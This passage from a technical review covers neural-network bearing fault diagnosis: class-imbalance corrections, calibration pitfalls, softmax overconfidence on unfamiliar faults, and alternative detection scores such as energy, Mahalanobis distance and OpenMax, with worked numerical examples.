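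Averaging a classifier's predicted probabilities over validation windows with the plant's class frequencies shows whether the shift is still in its outputs. The average for each class should match that class's share of the windows. If the average for "ball fault" is 9% and the share is 1%, the shift is still there.

Some bearing classifiers balance the classes inside the loss. *A class-weighted supervised contrastive learning long-tailed bearing fault diagnosis approach* (2023) uses logit-adjusted cross-entropy, a loss from Menon and colleagues (2021) that adds ln π_k to each logit during training only, where π_k is the frequency of class k in the training data. The network's logits then don't need to include the class frequencies, and softmax without the added term gives probabilities for a plant where all states are equally common. An operator who sees 98% from such a network has to add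 the log frequencies of the states in the real plant to the logits to get back to 34%.

### What a shift of the logits cannot repair

Adding a constant to a logit to correct for class frequency helps only if the network has learned to recognise the fault. In the Jiangnan data, the windows for each fault cover only one minute of vibration if they don't overlap. A plant's single recorded ball fault might supply just as many windows, all from one dent on one bearing. The network may learn the vibration of that particular housing, in which case the correction won't help it recognise the next ball fault.

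Imbalance can also erase the difference between two rare faults. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified model of a network trained for a very long time, optimising only the last layer's weights and input features. When the classes are balanced, their weight vectors spread as far apart as possible. As the imbalance grows, the vectors of the rare classes move together, an effect they call Minority Collapse and confirmed in experiments on real networks.

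The logit of class k is w_k·h + b_k, where h is the feature vector of the window, w_k is the weight vector of the class and b_k is its bias. If inner-race and ball faults have the same w, their logits differ by b_inner − b_ball for every window, so the odds between the two faults are constant. A base-rate correction changes this constant, but the odds are still the same for every window and can't be used to distinguish the faults.

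The collapse is easy to detect from the cosine of the angle between two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. When the vectors are fully spread, the cosine is −1/(K − 1) for K classes, or −0.33 for four. A cosine near 1 between the vectors of two rare faults means that the last layer barely separates them.

Training has to change in that case. One option, which Intharah and colleagues attribute to Kang and colleagues (2020), is to learn the features on the original data and then retrain only the last layer on balanced samples. The outputs still need the base-rate correction afterwards, and probably recalibration. Intharah and colleagues cite experiments by Zhong and colleagues (2021) in which networks trained on imbalanced data were more overconfident than networks trained on balanced data, even after this kind of retraining.

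### Why a low ECE can hide bad fault probabilities

A hypothetical test set has 10,000 windows, of which 100 are faulty. The classifier labels 9,900 windows healthy with a confidence of 0.995, and 99.5% of these labels are right. It labels the other 100 faulty with a confidence of 0.85, but only 50 of these are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is almost zero for the first group and 0.35 for the second. Because the second group contains only 1% of the windows, the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.0035. By that measure the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated, even though half its alarms are false and it gives each one a confidence of 0.85.

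Calculating a separate ECE for the fault class may not help. The usual version bins all the windows by their fault probability, and 9,900 of them are near zero, where the prediction is good, so the result is again 0.0035. The engineer can see the error only by looking at the 100 alarms alone, or at a reliability diagram that shows the number of windows in each bin.

The same effect appears in Liu's results. Among the five unbalanced baselines, the lowest ECE (0.008) is on the dataset with the fewest positive examples (34 out of 2,417). A model that gave every case a probability of 1.4% would have an ECE near zero on that dataset, but it would be useless for telling positive cases from negative ones.

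Calibration compares predictions with outcomes, so we have to select the windows by their prediction rather than their true class. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives a 34% fault probability to many windows that are in fact faulty, and on those windows alone its fault probabilities look far too low.

A small number of alarms limits how well we can check a classifier's confidence against its accuracy. If 5 out of 10 ball-fault alarms are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct alarms runs from about 19% to 81%. An average confidence of either 0.25 or 0.75 would be compatible with that result.

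### Rare faults rejected and unknown faults accepted

Imbalance also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, although the measurements come from image classification. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, examined the errors of three detectors on CIFAR10-LT, a set of small images in ten classes, the largest of which has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The detectors tended to reject images from rare classes as unknown and to accept unknown images as members of common classes.

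For a machine, accepting an unknown fault as "healthy" is a worse error than rejecting a known ball fault, because the system refers rejected cases to a person, who will probably find the fault, while nobody checks the accepted ones.

Liu and colleagues explain both errors with one factor. Let P(known|x) be the probability that x belongs to any known class, and P_bal(known|x) the same probability for a detector free of class imbalance. They derive

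P_bal(known|x) = β(x) · P(known|x), with β(x) = Σ_k γ_k(x) · p_k(x)/π_k

Here p_k(x) is the softmax probability of class k and π_k is its share of the training data. The factor γ_k(x) is 1/K times the ratio of the likelihood of x in class k under balanced data to its likelihood under imbalanced data. With balanced classes, γ_k and π_k are both 1/K and β is 1. With imbalanced classes, β is large when softmax favours a rare class and small when it favours a common one. The correction therefore accepts more inputs assigned to rare classes and rejects more assigned to common ones.

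In the plant where 97% of windows are healthy and each of three faults accounts for 1%, fixing every γ_k at 1/4 makes β 25 for a window that softmax assigns entirely to "ball fault" and 0.26 for one it assigns entirely to "healthy". Multiplying a probability by 25 can give a number above 1, so Liu and colleagues let the network learn γ and penalise products above 1.

The difficulty comes from their assumption that the overall distribution of inputs stays the same when the class frequencies change. If instead the distribution of signals within each class stays the same and only the frequencies change, Bayes' rule gives the same factor with γ_k = 1/K, but it multiplies the odds. If a window has a 50% chance of being familiar, that chance then rises to 96% if softmax classifies it as a ball fault and falls to 20% if softmax classifies it as healthy.

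The experiments support the learned factor more than the class frequencies. On CIFAR10-LT, the uncorrected detector had an AUROC of 90.06%. Training with a constant γ gave 89.75%, one learned γ per class gave 92.04%, and a γ that also depends on the image gave 92.23%. Reducing the imbalance helped more than any of these changes. Outlier exposure trains the network on unrelated images as examples of the unknown, and its AUROC rose from 89.77% to 93.13% when the imbalance fell from 100:1 to 50:1.

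Better features also help. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network pretrained on a large image collection. The table combines its results on CIFAR10-LT with those of Liu and colleagues. The last column gives the share of unknown images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. PASCL and COCL are earlier methods for imbalanced data, and ImOOD is Liu and colleagues' method.

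| Method | AUROC | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.3% | 66.1% |
| PASCL | 91.0% | 33.4% |
| PASCL with ImOOD | 92.9% | 28.7% |
| COCL | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| COCL with ImOOD | 93.6% | 28.5% |
| Pretrained network, maximum softmax probability | 94.1% | 23.2% |
| Pretrained network with graph | 97.4% | 10.6% |

With a pretrained network, the ordinary softmax score beat several specialised methods. The rise from 72.3% is not due to pretraining alone, because Udayangani and colleagues also trained on unrelated images. Their graph method links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and combines the features of the linked images. It raised accuracy on the rare classes from 78.1% to 88.8%, while accuracy on the common ones fell from 93.2% to 90.7%. The graph needs other test images as neighbours, so it is awkward to use in a monitor that receives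 one window at a time.

Switching to another score does not avoid the bias. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same head-class bias in energy scores, which are computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) argues that distances in feature space are unreliable too, because a rare class has too few examples to show where its region ends.

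The recent methods therefore treat common and rare classes differently during training. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) varies how strongly training pulls the examples of each rare class together and pushes unrelated images away from the common classes. Anudeep and Sundaresan train one classifier biased towards common classes, one biased towards rare classes and one biased towards neither, plus a fourth that only separates known from unknown. They report average reductions in the share of unknown images accepted of 8.45% for retinal images, 13.02% for skin images and 36.90% for tissue images.

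All these detection results come from images, and most of the methods need many unrelated examples for training. For vibration data, recordings from other machines might be used, but they may not look much like the monitored machine's unknown faults. Fault-diagnosis studies that report calibration or rejection for each class under imbalance are hard to find, so an engineer has to measure both on the plant's own data.

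A test should give the rejection rate for each known class, because the overall acceptance rate can be high even when the system rejects every fault. Among 1,000 known windows, 970 healthy and 30 faulty, a threshold that accepts 95% rejects 50 windows, which could include all 30 faults. For a held-out fault class, the test should count how many windows the system accepts as "healthy".

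## Why unfamiliar faults can receive high confidence

Imbalanced training data makes unknown faults harder to detect, but a classifier trained on balanced data can also misclassify them with high confidence. The remedy depends on whether the cause is softmax itself or the layers before it.

### No output for "none of these"

A softmax classifier has to divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on. In the extreme case, a network trained only on healthy windows has a single output, and softmax returns 1 for any input.

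Training doesn't determine how the network should divide probability among the known classes for a new fault, because the loss depends only on the training windows. In *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives*, Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg (2024) trained two ordinary networks on recordings from gearboxes with no fault, a missing tooth or a chipped tooth. Both networks were fairly accurate on these conditions, but they gave conflicting probabilities for an eccentric gear, a fault absent from the training data.

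Dividing the probability among known classes doesn't have to produce high confidence, since each of three classes could get a third. But that requires nearly equal logits. If h is the list of features that reaches the last layer, the gap between the logits of two classes is

g = (w_1 − w_2)·h + b_1 − b_2

where w and b are the weights and bias of each class. The decision boundary is where g = 0, and the distance from h to the boundary is |g| divided by the length of w_1 − w_2. For a trained two-class network, confidence depends only on this distance. If h moves parallel to the boundary, the confidence stays the same, however far h gets from every training window.

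Suppose a classifier uses two features, vibration strength at the inner-race frequency (x_1) and at the ball-fault frequency (x_2). Healthy bearings have values near 0 for both, and a typical inner-race fault has x_1 = 2. A network trained on these two conditions might learn g = 3x_1 − 3, where g is the logit for "inner-race fault" minus the logit for "healthy". The formula leaves out x_2, which was close to zero in all the training data. A healthy window with x_1 = 0 then has g = −3 and a confidence of 0.953 in "healthy". A severe ball fault with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 10 gets the same diagnosis and confidence.

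### How amplification raises confidence

In the same example, a doubtful window with x_1 = 1.2 has a confidence of only 0.646 in "inner-race fault". Multiplying the signal by α multiplies x_1 by α, so the gap becomes 3.6α − 3:

| Amplification α | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.9999997 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.999999999999995 |

If a wrong sensor setting causes the amplification, the classifier's confidence rises to nearly 1 without any new evidence about the bearing. The amplification can also change the diagnosis. A healthy window with x_1 = 0.2 reaches the decision boundary at α = 5, and at α = 10 the classifier labels it an inner-race fault with a confidence of 0.953.

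Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep networks behave in the same way if they use ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative values with zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of these choices, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, logits = Vx + a. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.
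2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. As α grows, the input αx therefore ends up in one region and stays there.
3. In that region the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of all the others in proportion to α, and its confidence approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two rows of V are identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It covers networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it only divides every gap by a constant, which a larger α offsets.

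Hein and colleagues also measured the factor α by which images of random noise had to be multiplied for a network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on photographs. Training the networks to give uniform probabilities on noise raised the median for the digit network to 3 × 10¹⁵, but it stayed at 9.9 for the photograph network with 100 classes.

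Other architectures avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ordinary network and adds an extra class. It proves that this prevents confidence from becoming arbitrarily high, and that in a ReLU network the extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

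### Different faults with the same features

A new fault can also receive high confidence without being extreme. A network tends to discard whatever doesn't help separate the known classes, as the classifier above discarded x_2. Two different signals can then produce the same features h, and no score calculated from h alone can tell them apart.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Open-Set Recognition Methods for Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, found such overlap in two bearing datasets. The Case Western Reserve data contains ball, inner-race and outer-race damage with diameters of 7, 14 and 21 mil (thousandths of an inch). When they held out all the 7-mil faults, the features of the 7-mil ball fault were extremely similar to those of the known 21-mil ball fault. Confusing the two is a mild error for a maintenance engineer, since "ball fault" is still correct and only the size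 is wrong.

Xu and colleagues' results on data from Xi'an Jiaotong University are more worrying. The data include outer-race faults and faults of the cage, the part that keeps the balls apart. A network trained on every condition in the test classified all the test windows correctly. But when they left either of these two faults out of training, its features fell in the same region as the other fault's, and every method they tried performed poorly. The recordings evidently contain a difference that the network learns only if training requires it. Each condition seems to come from a single bearing, though, so part of that difference may be between the bearings rather than the faults.

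Making each known class more compact doesn't necessarily help. Several of the methods pull the features of a class together during training, which should leave more empty space for unknown faults. But with the 7-mil faults held out, a plain convolutional network performed best. Xu and colleagues explain that the other methods had drawn the unknown ball fault too close to the known one to separate them.

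### Why softmax often detects unfamiliar inputs anyway

Softmax confidence nevertheless detects many unfamiliar images. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu report AUROCs of 75% to 99% across image datasets and architectures. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues attribute softmax's success to two tendencies of trained networks.

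Training spreads the weight vectors of the classes evenly. Pearce and colleagues proved that a regularised cross-entropy loss is smallest when all the weight vectors have the same length, the biases are zero and the vectors are as far apart as possible. The weights they measured in trained networks came reasonably close to this.

A numerical example from their proofs shows why even spacing matters. In it, three classes have the unevenly spaced weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A feature vector of (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third class's weight vector and has a confidence of 0.665. The feature vector (0.9, −0.44) is about as long but points 26 degrees away from that direction, so it should look less familiar, yet its confidence is 0.700. With three evenly spaced classes, turning a feature vector away from the nearest weight vector always lowers the confidence.

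Pearce and colleagues also tested this. They trained networks on three handwritten digits, with the last layer's weights either fixed in various arrangements or left trainable, and used images of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% in every case, but AUROC for detecting the clothing was high only when the weights were evenly spaced or trainable. High accuracy on known faults is therefore no evidence that a network can distinguish them from unknown ones.

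The other tendency is filtering. The layers of a deep network respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar input seldom contains these patterns at full strength or in the usual combination, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class. If the weight vectors are evenly spaced and have length 1, a simplified formula for the confidence is

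confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−r · (1/(K − 1) + c)))

where r is the length of the feature vector and c the cosine of its angle to the nearest class. With four classes, r = 6 and c = 1 give a confidence of 0.999, while r = 3 and c = 0.6 give 0.846. Shortening the feature vector has the same effect as raising the temperature.

To test the filter, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features that resembled the digits. In a separate test, deeper networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images even after their accuracy had stopped improving.

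They argue that the familiar two-dimensional plots of softmax failing far from the training data are misleading. With only two inputs, a network has few features to extract, and the easiest way to create an outlier is to magnify an ordinary example. Images have thousands of inputs, and the maximum pixel intensity limits how far an example can be magnified.

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much each cause contributes to the remaining failures. They trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Predictive entropy had a mean AUROC of 88.4%. A density score, which measures how common a feature vector is in the training data, reached 92.6%. The 4.2-point difference represents cases where the features contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input but softmax loses it, through extrapolation or because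 the known classes overlap. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar images that share features with known ones.

| Training data | AUROC with entropy | Points lost to extrapolation and class overlap | Points lost to shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
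| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The last column may be too high because it also includes any errors in the density score. The balance between the causes varies a lot. For clothing, softmax accounts for most of the missing points, while for CIFAR-100 most of the loss occurs before the features reach softmax.

Pretraining removed nearly all of the loss. Pearce and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, and fine-tuned it on satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves. The mean AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 99.5% with entropy and 100.0% with the density score. A network that has learned many kinds of features apparently retains more of the information that distinguishes new images from familiar ones.

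### What carries over to machines

Raw vibration has no fixed maximum like pixel intensity, and the limits of sensors and recorders are often far above the levels in the training data. Recording acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity multiplies every sample by 9.81, and a wrong sensor setting can easily change the samples by a factor of 10. The scaling result of Hein and colleagues is therefore a practical concern for a network that receives raw amplitudes.

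Normalising each window removes this risk, because α cancels and every window ends up with the same length. But in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) standardise new data with statistics from the historical data, so an unusually large signal stays unusually large.

After normalisation, a fault that makes the vibration louder without changing its shape is indistinguishable from a healthy bearing. A separate alarm on the overall vibration level would still detect it.

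The bigger difference from the image tests is how similar the unfamiliar inputs are to the known ones. A new bearing fault comes from the same sensor, and often from the same shaft and housing, as the known faults. Clothing has much less in common with digits. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier shows how much this matters:

| Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC against digits | Mean confidence after training on noise |
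|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.991 | – | 0.986 |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 97.2% | 0.239 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 88.3% | 0.752 |

The digit classifier is much more confident about letters, which share strokes with digits, than about clothing. Training on noise greatly reduced its confidence on clothing but barely changed it on letters. An unknown bearing fault probably shares features with known faults, as letters do with digits, so training on artificial noise may not be enough to detect it.

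The argument of Pearce and colleagues is also weaker for noisy fault data, because they tested it on datasets whose classes overlap little. If mild inner-race damage looks like a healthy bearing, the classifier rightly gives low confidence to some windows from known classes, and an unknown fault has to score even lower to stand out. They cite an experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) that added ambiguous digits to the training data. Softmax then distinguished clothing images from digits with an AUROC of 84.0%, whereas Pearce and colleagues measured around 94% with ordinary digits.

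The theorem about even spacing assumes balanced classes, which few plants have. With strong imbalance, the weight vectors of rare faults can merge. The biases are also a problem. When a window triggers almost none of the learned features, h is close to zero and each logit is close to its bias. With zero biases, the classes would share the probability almost equally, which is the right response to an unknown fault. But if the biases reflect the class frequencies of a plant where 97% of windows are healthy, the classifier will label such a window healthy with a confidence of about 0.97, and filtering will hide the unknown fault.

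The benefits of depth and pretraining may not carry over fully either. A classifier using a dozen hand-designed vibration statistics is closer to the two-dimensional illustrations than to a deep image network, because most of the feature extraction happens before training. Pretraining on recordings from many machines might help, but the near-perfect scores above come from telling pets from satellite images, which is much easier than telling one bearing fault from another.

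### Measurements on held-out faults

Fault-diagnosis papers usually report how many unknown windows a system rejects, but not the confidence it assigns to them. For one bearing network, however, that confidence can be calculated from the published thresholds.

Jalayer and colleagues held out each of the six Case Western conditions in turn, trained on the other five and flagged windows whose predictive entropy exceeded a threshold. Their simplest model is a convolutional network with an LSTM (a layer that processes sequences) and a softmax output. It averages ten predictions, each made with some of the network's connections randomly switched off, so it differs slightly from a plain softmax classifier. Averaging usually lowers confidence, so a single prediction would probably be at least as confident.

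For any given confidence, entropy is lowest when all the remaining probability belongs to one other class. An entropy below the ball-fault threshold of 0.0206 therefore requires a confidence of at least 0.997. The table applies this calculation to the results of Jalayer and colleagues:

| Held-out condition | Known windows flagged | Held-out windows not flagged | Minimum confidence of the windows not flagged |
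|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5.3% | 58.6% | 0.9981 |
| Inner-race fault | 11.8% | 18.6% | 0.9979 |
| Ball fault | 2.9% | 45.1% | 0.9970 |
| Outer-race fault, centred | 21.5% | 19.9% | 0.9989 |
| Outer-race fault, orthogonal | 8.9% | 18.2% | 0.9986 |
| Outer-race fault, opposite | 3.5% | 11.4% | 0.9996 |

Nearly half of the windows with an unseen ball fault received a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of at least 0.997. Unbounded amplification can't explain this, because every output of an LSTM lies between −1 and 1. Shared features are a likelier cause, although the experiment didn't test for them. The score was still informative, because on average it flagged 71.4% of the held-out windows and only 9.0% of the known ones.

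Li and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability on faults in chemical plants and heating equipment. Their largest experiment uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. They trained on 13 known conditions in two operating modes and added one new fault for testing. The test set contained all the windows from the new fault but only a tenth of those from the known conditions. If every condition has the same number of windows, a classifier that never rejected the new fault would have an accuracy of at most about 57%.

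For operating modes 1 and 2, accuracy was 91.9% when the new fault was the loss of a feed stream, 87.4% when it was a fluctuating cooling-water temperature, and 56.9% when it was a fault whose cause the simulation doesn't specify. In all three tests the system rejected 1.9% of known windows. Softmax confidence therefore caught most windows of the first two faults and almost none of the third, a difference that an average over several held-out faults would not show.

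Softmax failed on a real test rig for temperature control. Li and colleagues trained a network on normal operation and a blocked pump, then added a blocked pipe. Softmax's accuracy was 28.97%, and three other scores gave the same figure, as would happen if all four accepted every window of the new fault as a known condition. A score that also uses the network's features reached 99.5%. The features apparently still distinguished the blocked pipe, so the failure lay in the outputs and not in features the new fault shared with the known conditions.

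*An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* reports confidence values for a plain softmax network that uses another kind of sensor data, recognising hand gestures from changes in a WiFi signal. The experiment left out each of six gestures in turn and trained the network on the other five. Mean confidence was between 0.760 and 0.834 on the unknown gestures and between 0.903 and 0.913 on the known ones. Between 49.7% and 74.3% of the unknown samples received a confidence above 0.8. The network was also overconfident on known gestures, where its test accuracy was only 77 to 84%.

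### Plotting confidence for each held-out fault

The large differences between faults mean that an engineer needs to test each one separately:

1. Remove every recording of one fault, including all sizes of damage, and retrain the network from the start.
2. Run the held-out windows through the network, along with known windows from recordings that were not used for training.
3. Save the diagnosis, the confidence and g, the top logit's lead over all the other classes combined.
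4. Plot the two distributions of g on the same axis. Confidence values near 1 would bunch together and hide the differences.
5. Repeat for every other fault.

Softmax confidence can detect that fault if the distributions barely overlap. If they overlap more, the saved diagnoses show how many windows the classifier labelled "healthy", which is the most dangerous error.

To find the cause of a confident misdiagnosis, an engineer can measure the distance from the window's features to those of the nearest training window and compare it with the same distance for test windows from known classes. If the distance is much larger, the features still distinguish the new fault, and a score based on them may detect it. If the distances are similar, the network has probably discarded the difference, and the engineer needs to change the training, the input or the sensor.

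Amplification needs a separate test, in which the raw recordings are multiplied by 2, 5 and 10 before any preprocessing. If the system normalises each window correctly, the confidence should not change.

The held-out test can be too pessimistic when there are few known faults. A network trained on two faults instead of three may learn less detailed features, so the complete network may detect a new fault better than the test result indicates. The test can also be too optimistic, because an unknown fault may resemble a healthy bearing more closely than any fault in the archive does.

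## Scores from logits, features and physical frequencies

A network that misses an unknown fault may still contain the information needed to detect it. On the temperature-control rig of Li and colleagues, the softmax output classified a blocked pipe as a known condition, although the features apparently distinguished it. In such cases, an engineer can keep the network and calculate a different score from the same forward pass. How much this helps depends on where the network loses the information. Softmax discards part of the information in the logits, the last layer discards most of the information in the features, and the earlier layers discard much of the information in the signal.

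### Energy and maximum logit

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The logits (10, 0, 0) and (3, −7, −7) therefore both give the top class a probability of 0.9999. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives this as a reason to use the logits instead.

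The simplest such score is the largest logit itself, the maximum logit. The energy score uses all the logits:

E = −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Lower energy means a more familiar input. The two examples have energies of about −10 and −3, so energy separates them where softmax cannot. The sign convention is worth checking before setting a threshold, because some papers, including *MM++* (2026), reverse it so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

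Taking the logarithm of softmax shows how closely the scores are related:

−E = z_max − ln p_max

The term −ln p_max lies between 0 and ln K, so −E exceeds the maximum logit by at most 1.39 when there are four classes, and by almost nothing when the diagnosis is confident.

The size of the logits helps detect unknown faults when known classes overlap. Suppose a network has the classes healthy, inner-race fault and ball fault. A mildly damaged inner race gives logits of (4, 3, −7), and an unknown fault that triggers few of the learned features gives (3, −1.5, −1.5). Softmax confidence is 0.731 for the mild damage and 0.978 for the unknown fault, so it wrongly ranks the unknown fault as more familiar. The energies are −4.31 for the mild damage and −3.02 for the unknown fault. Higher energy indicates a less familiar input, so energy ranks the two correctly.

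The same property makes energy worse at finding ordinary mistakes. If the probabilities are right, the window with mild damage has a 27% chance of being misdiagnosed, yet its energy looks reassuring. Chen and colleagues compared how well the two scores detect misdiagnosed bearings. Energy had an AUROC of 0.971 on the Paderborn data and 0.968 on the Jiangnan data, both slightly lower than for softmax confidence.

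In many networks, the constant that softmax removes carries little information. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, drives that sum towards zero, so the average logit becomes nearly the same for every window. In both windows above, the logits add up to zero, and energy differs from softmax only because it treats overlap differently. With two classes and a constant average logit, energy, maximum logit and softmax rank the windows identically. Plotting the average logit for known and held-out windows shows whether the constant can help tell them apart.

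Neither score protects against amplification, which usually makes the largest logit of a ReLU network grow along with the confidence.

### Distances in feature space

The last layer discards far more information than softmax does. With 384 features and four classes, the logits depend on at most four directions in feature space. A feature vector can change along the other 380 without changing any logit, so no score calculated from logits can detect the change.

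Mahalanobis distance uses all the features. It measures how far a window lies from the nearest class, in units of the usual variation:

1. Run the training windows through the finished network and save their feature vectors h.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector its class mean and calculate one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new window, calculate d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest.

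The program needs to store only the class means and the inverse of Σ. In the earlier two-feature example, softmax confidently gave the label "healthy" to a severe ball fault with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 10. If each feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 among windows of the same condition, the ball fault lies 50 standard deviations from the healthy mean, while a typical healthy window lies about 1.4 away.

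Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The program stores every training feature vector and measures the distance from a new window's feature vector to the k-th closest stored one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses Euclidean distance between logit vectors, and also defines a version that searches only within one class.

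Storage is rarely a problem for a bearing monitor. The network of Chen and colleagues computes 384 features per window, and storing them for all 10,546 Jiangnan training windows takes 16 MB in single precision. The covariance matrix takes 0.6 MB.

Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor Mahalanobis distance is reliably better than softmax confidence on images. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 scores on five image classifiers. The AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance ranged from 44.8% to 83.6%, while softmax confidence stayed between 74.4% and 85.0%. Plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 74.5%, compared with 79.2% for softmax. The gap was larger in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), where Mahalanobis distance scored 61.5% on one network, compared with 82.0% for softmax. On another network it scored 45.9%,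 which is worse than guessing, while softmax scored 73.3%.

Mahalanobis++ repairs much of this by dividing each feature vector by its length before step 2. It averaged 83.6% in the comparison by Yang, Kim and Bahk, whose own score reached 84.9%. This score removes the part of h that points along the predicted class's weight vector, compares the direction of the remainder with the average for that class, and adds the result to the energy score. The remainder doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, so the comparison and the energy score tend to fail on different images.

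### Too few examples of a fault

A covariance matrix for 384 features has 73,920 separate entries, and a plant may have only a few dozen windows of a given fault. An estimate from n windows has variation in at most n − 1 directions, so it has no inverse if n is less than or equal to the number of features.

Even with a larger sample, distances measured on the training windows can be misleading. Suppose a fault has 200 training windows, 128 normally distributed features and its own covariance matrix. The training windows have an average squared distance of 127 from their mean. For new windows of the same fault, the average is 366, because the matrix also fits random variation in the 200 training windows. A threshold based on the training distances would reject most of the new windows, so the engineer has to set it on windows that were not used to estimate Σ. Windows cut from one continuous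 recording also resemble each other, which makes the effective sample smaller than 200.

Sharing one matrix among all classes, as in step 3, gives a more stable estimate but averages their variation. In the earlier plant, 97% of windows are healthy. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in healthy windows and 0.5 in faulty ones, the shared value is 0.13. A faulty window at an ordinary distance of 0.5 from its class mean then appears 3.8 standard deviations away, and the system may reject a fault that was in its training data.

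Nearest-neighbour distance has a similar problem. If k is 10 and the archive contains eight ball-fault windows, the tenth neighbour of every new ball fault belongs to another class, so all ball faults look unfamiliar. k has to be smaller than the number of windows of the rarest fault, and preferably smaller than the number of separate recordings of it.

In the experiments of Yang, Kim and Bahk, scarce data affected the shared-covariance method much less than nearest-neighbour distance. On one network, reducing the stored examples from the full training set to about 13 images per class lowered the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 77.8% to 44.8%. Mahalanobis++ fell only from 84.8% to 84.1%, because it could still estimate its covariance from almost 13,000 images pooled across 1,000 classes. With 13 windows from each of four bearing conditions, it would have only 52 windows for that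 estimate.

### Modelling the tails of class distances

Any distance needs a cut-off, and the edge of a class depends on its most extreme windows. Xu and colleagues set theirs at the largest value among the training windows, so a single odd window can move the limit. Extreme value theory offers a smoother choice. It shows that the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. Open-set methods, which classify known classes and reject unknown ones, usually fit the Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class. A new window at distance d then has the rejection probability

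q = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

for d above τ, where τ, λ and κ come from the fit. With τ = 3, λ = 1.5 and κ = 2, a distance of 4 gives q = 0.36 and a distance of 6 gives q = 0.98.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, builds this probability into the classifier's output. *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor* describes the procedure:

1. Average the logit vectors of the correctly classified training examples in each class.
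2. Measure each example's distance from its class average and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, calculate q for the classes with the highest logits.
4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to its q and add the removed amounts to form the logit of an extra "unknown" class.
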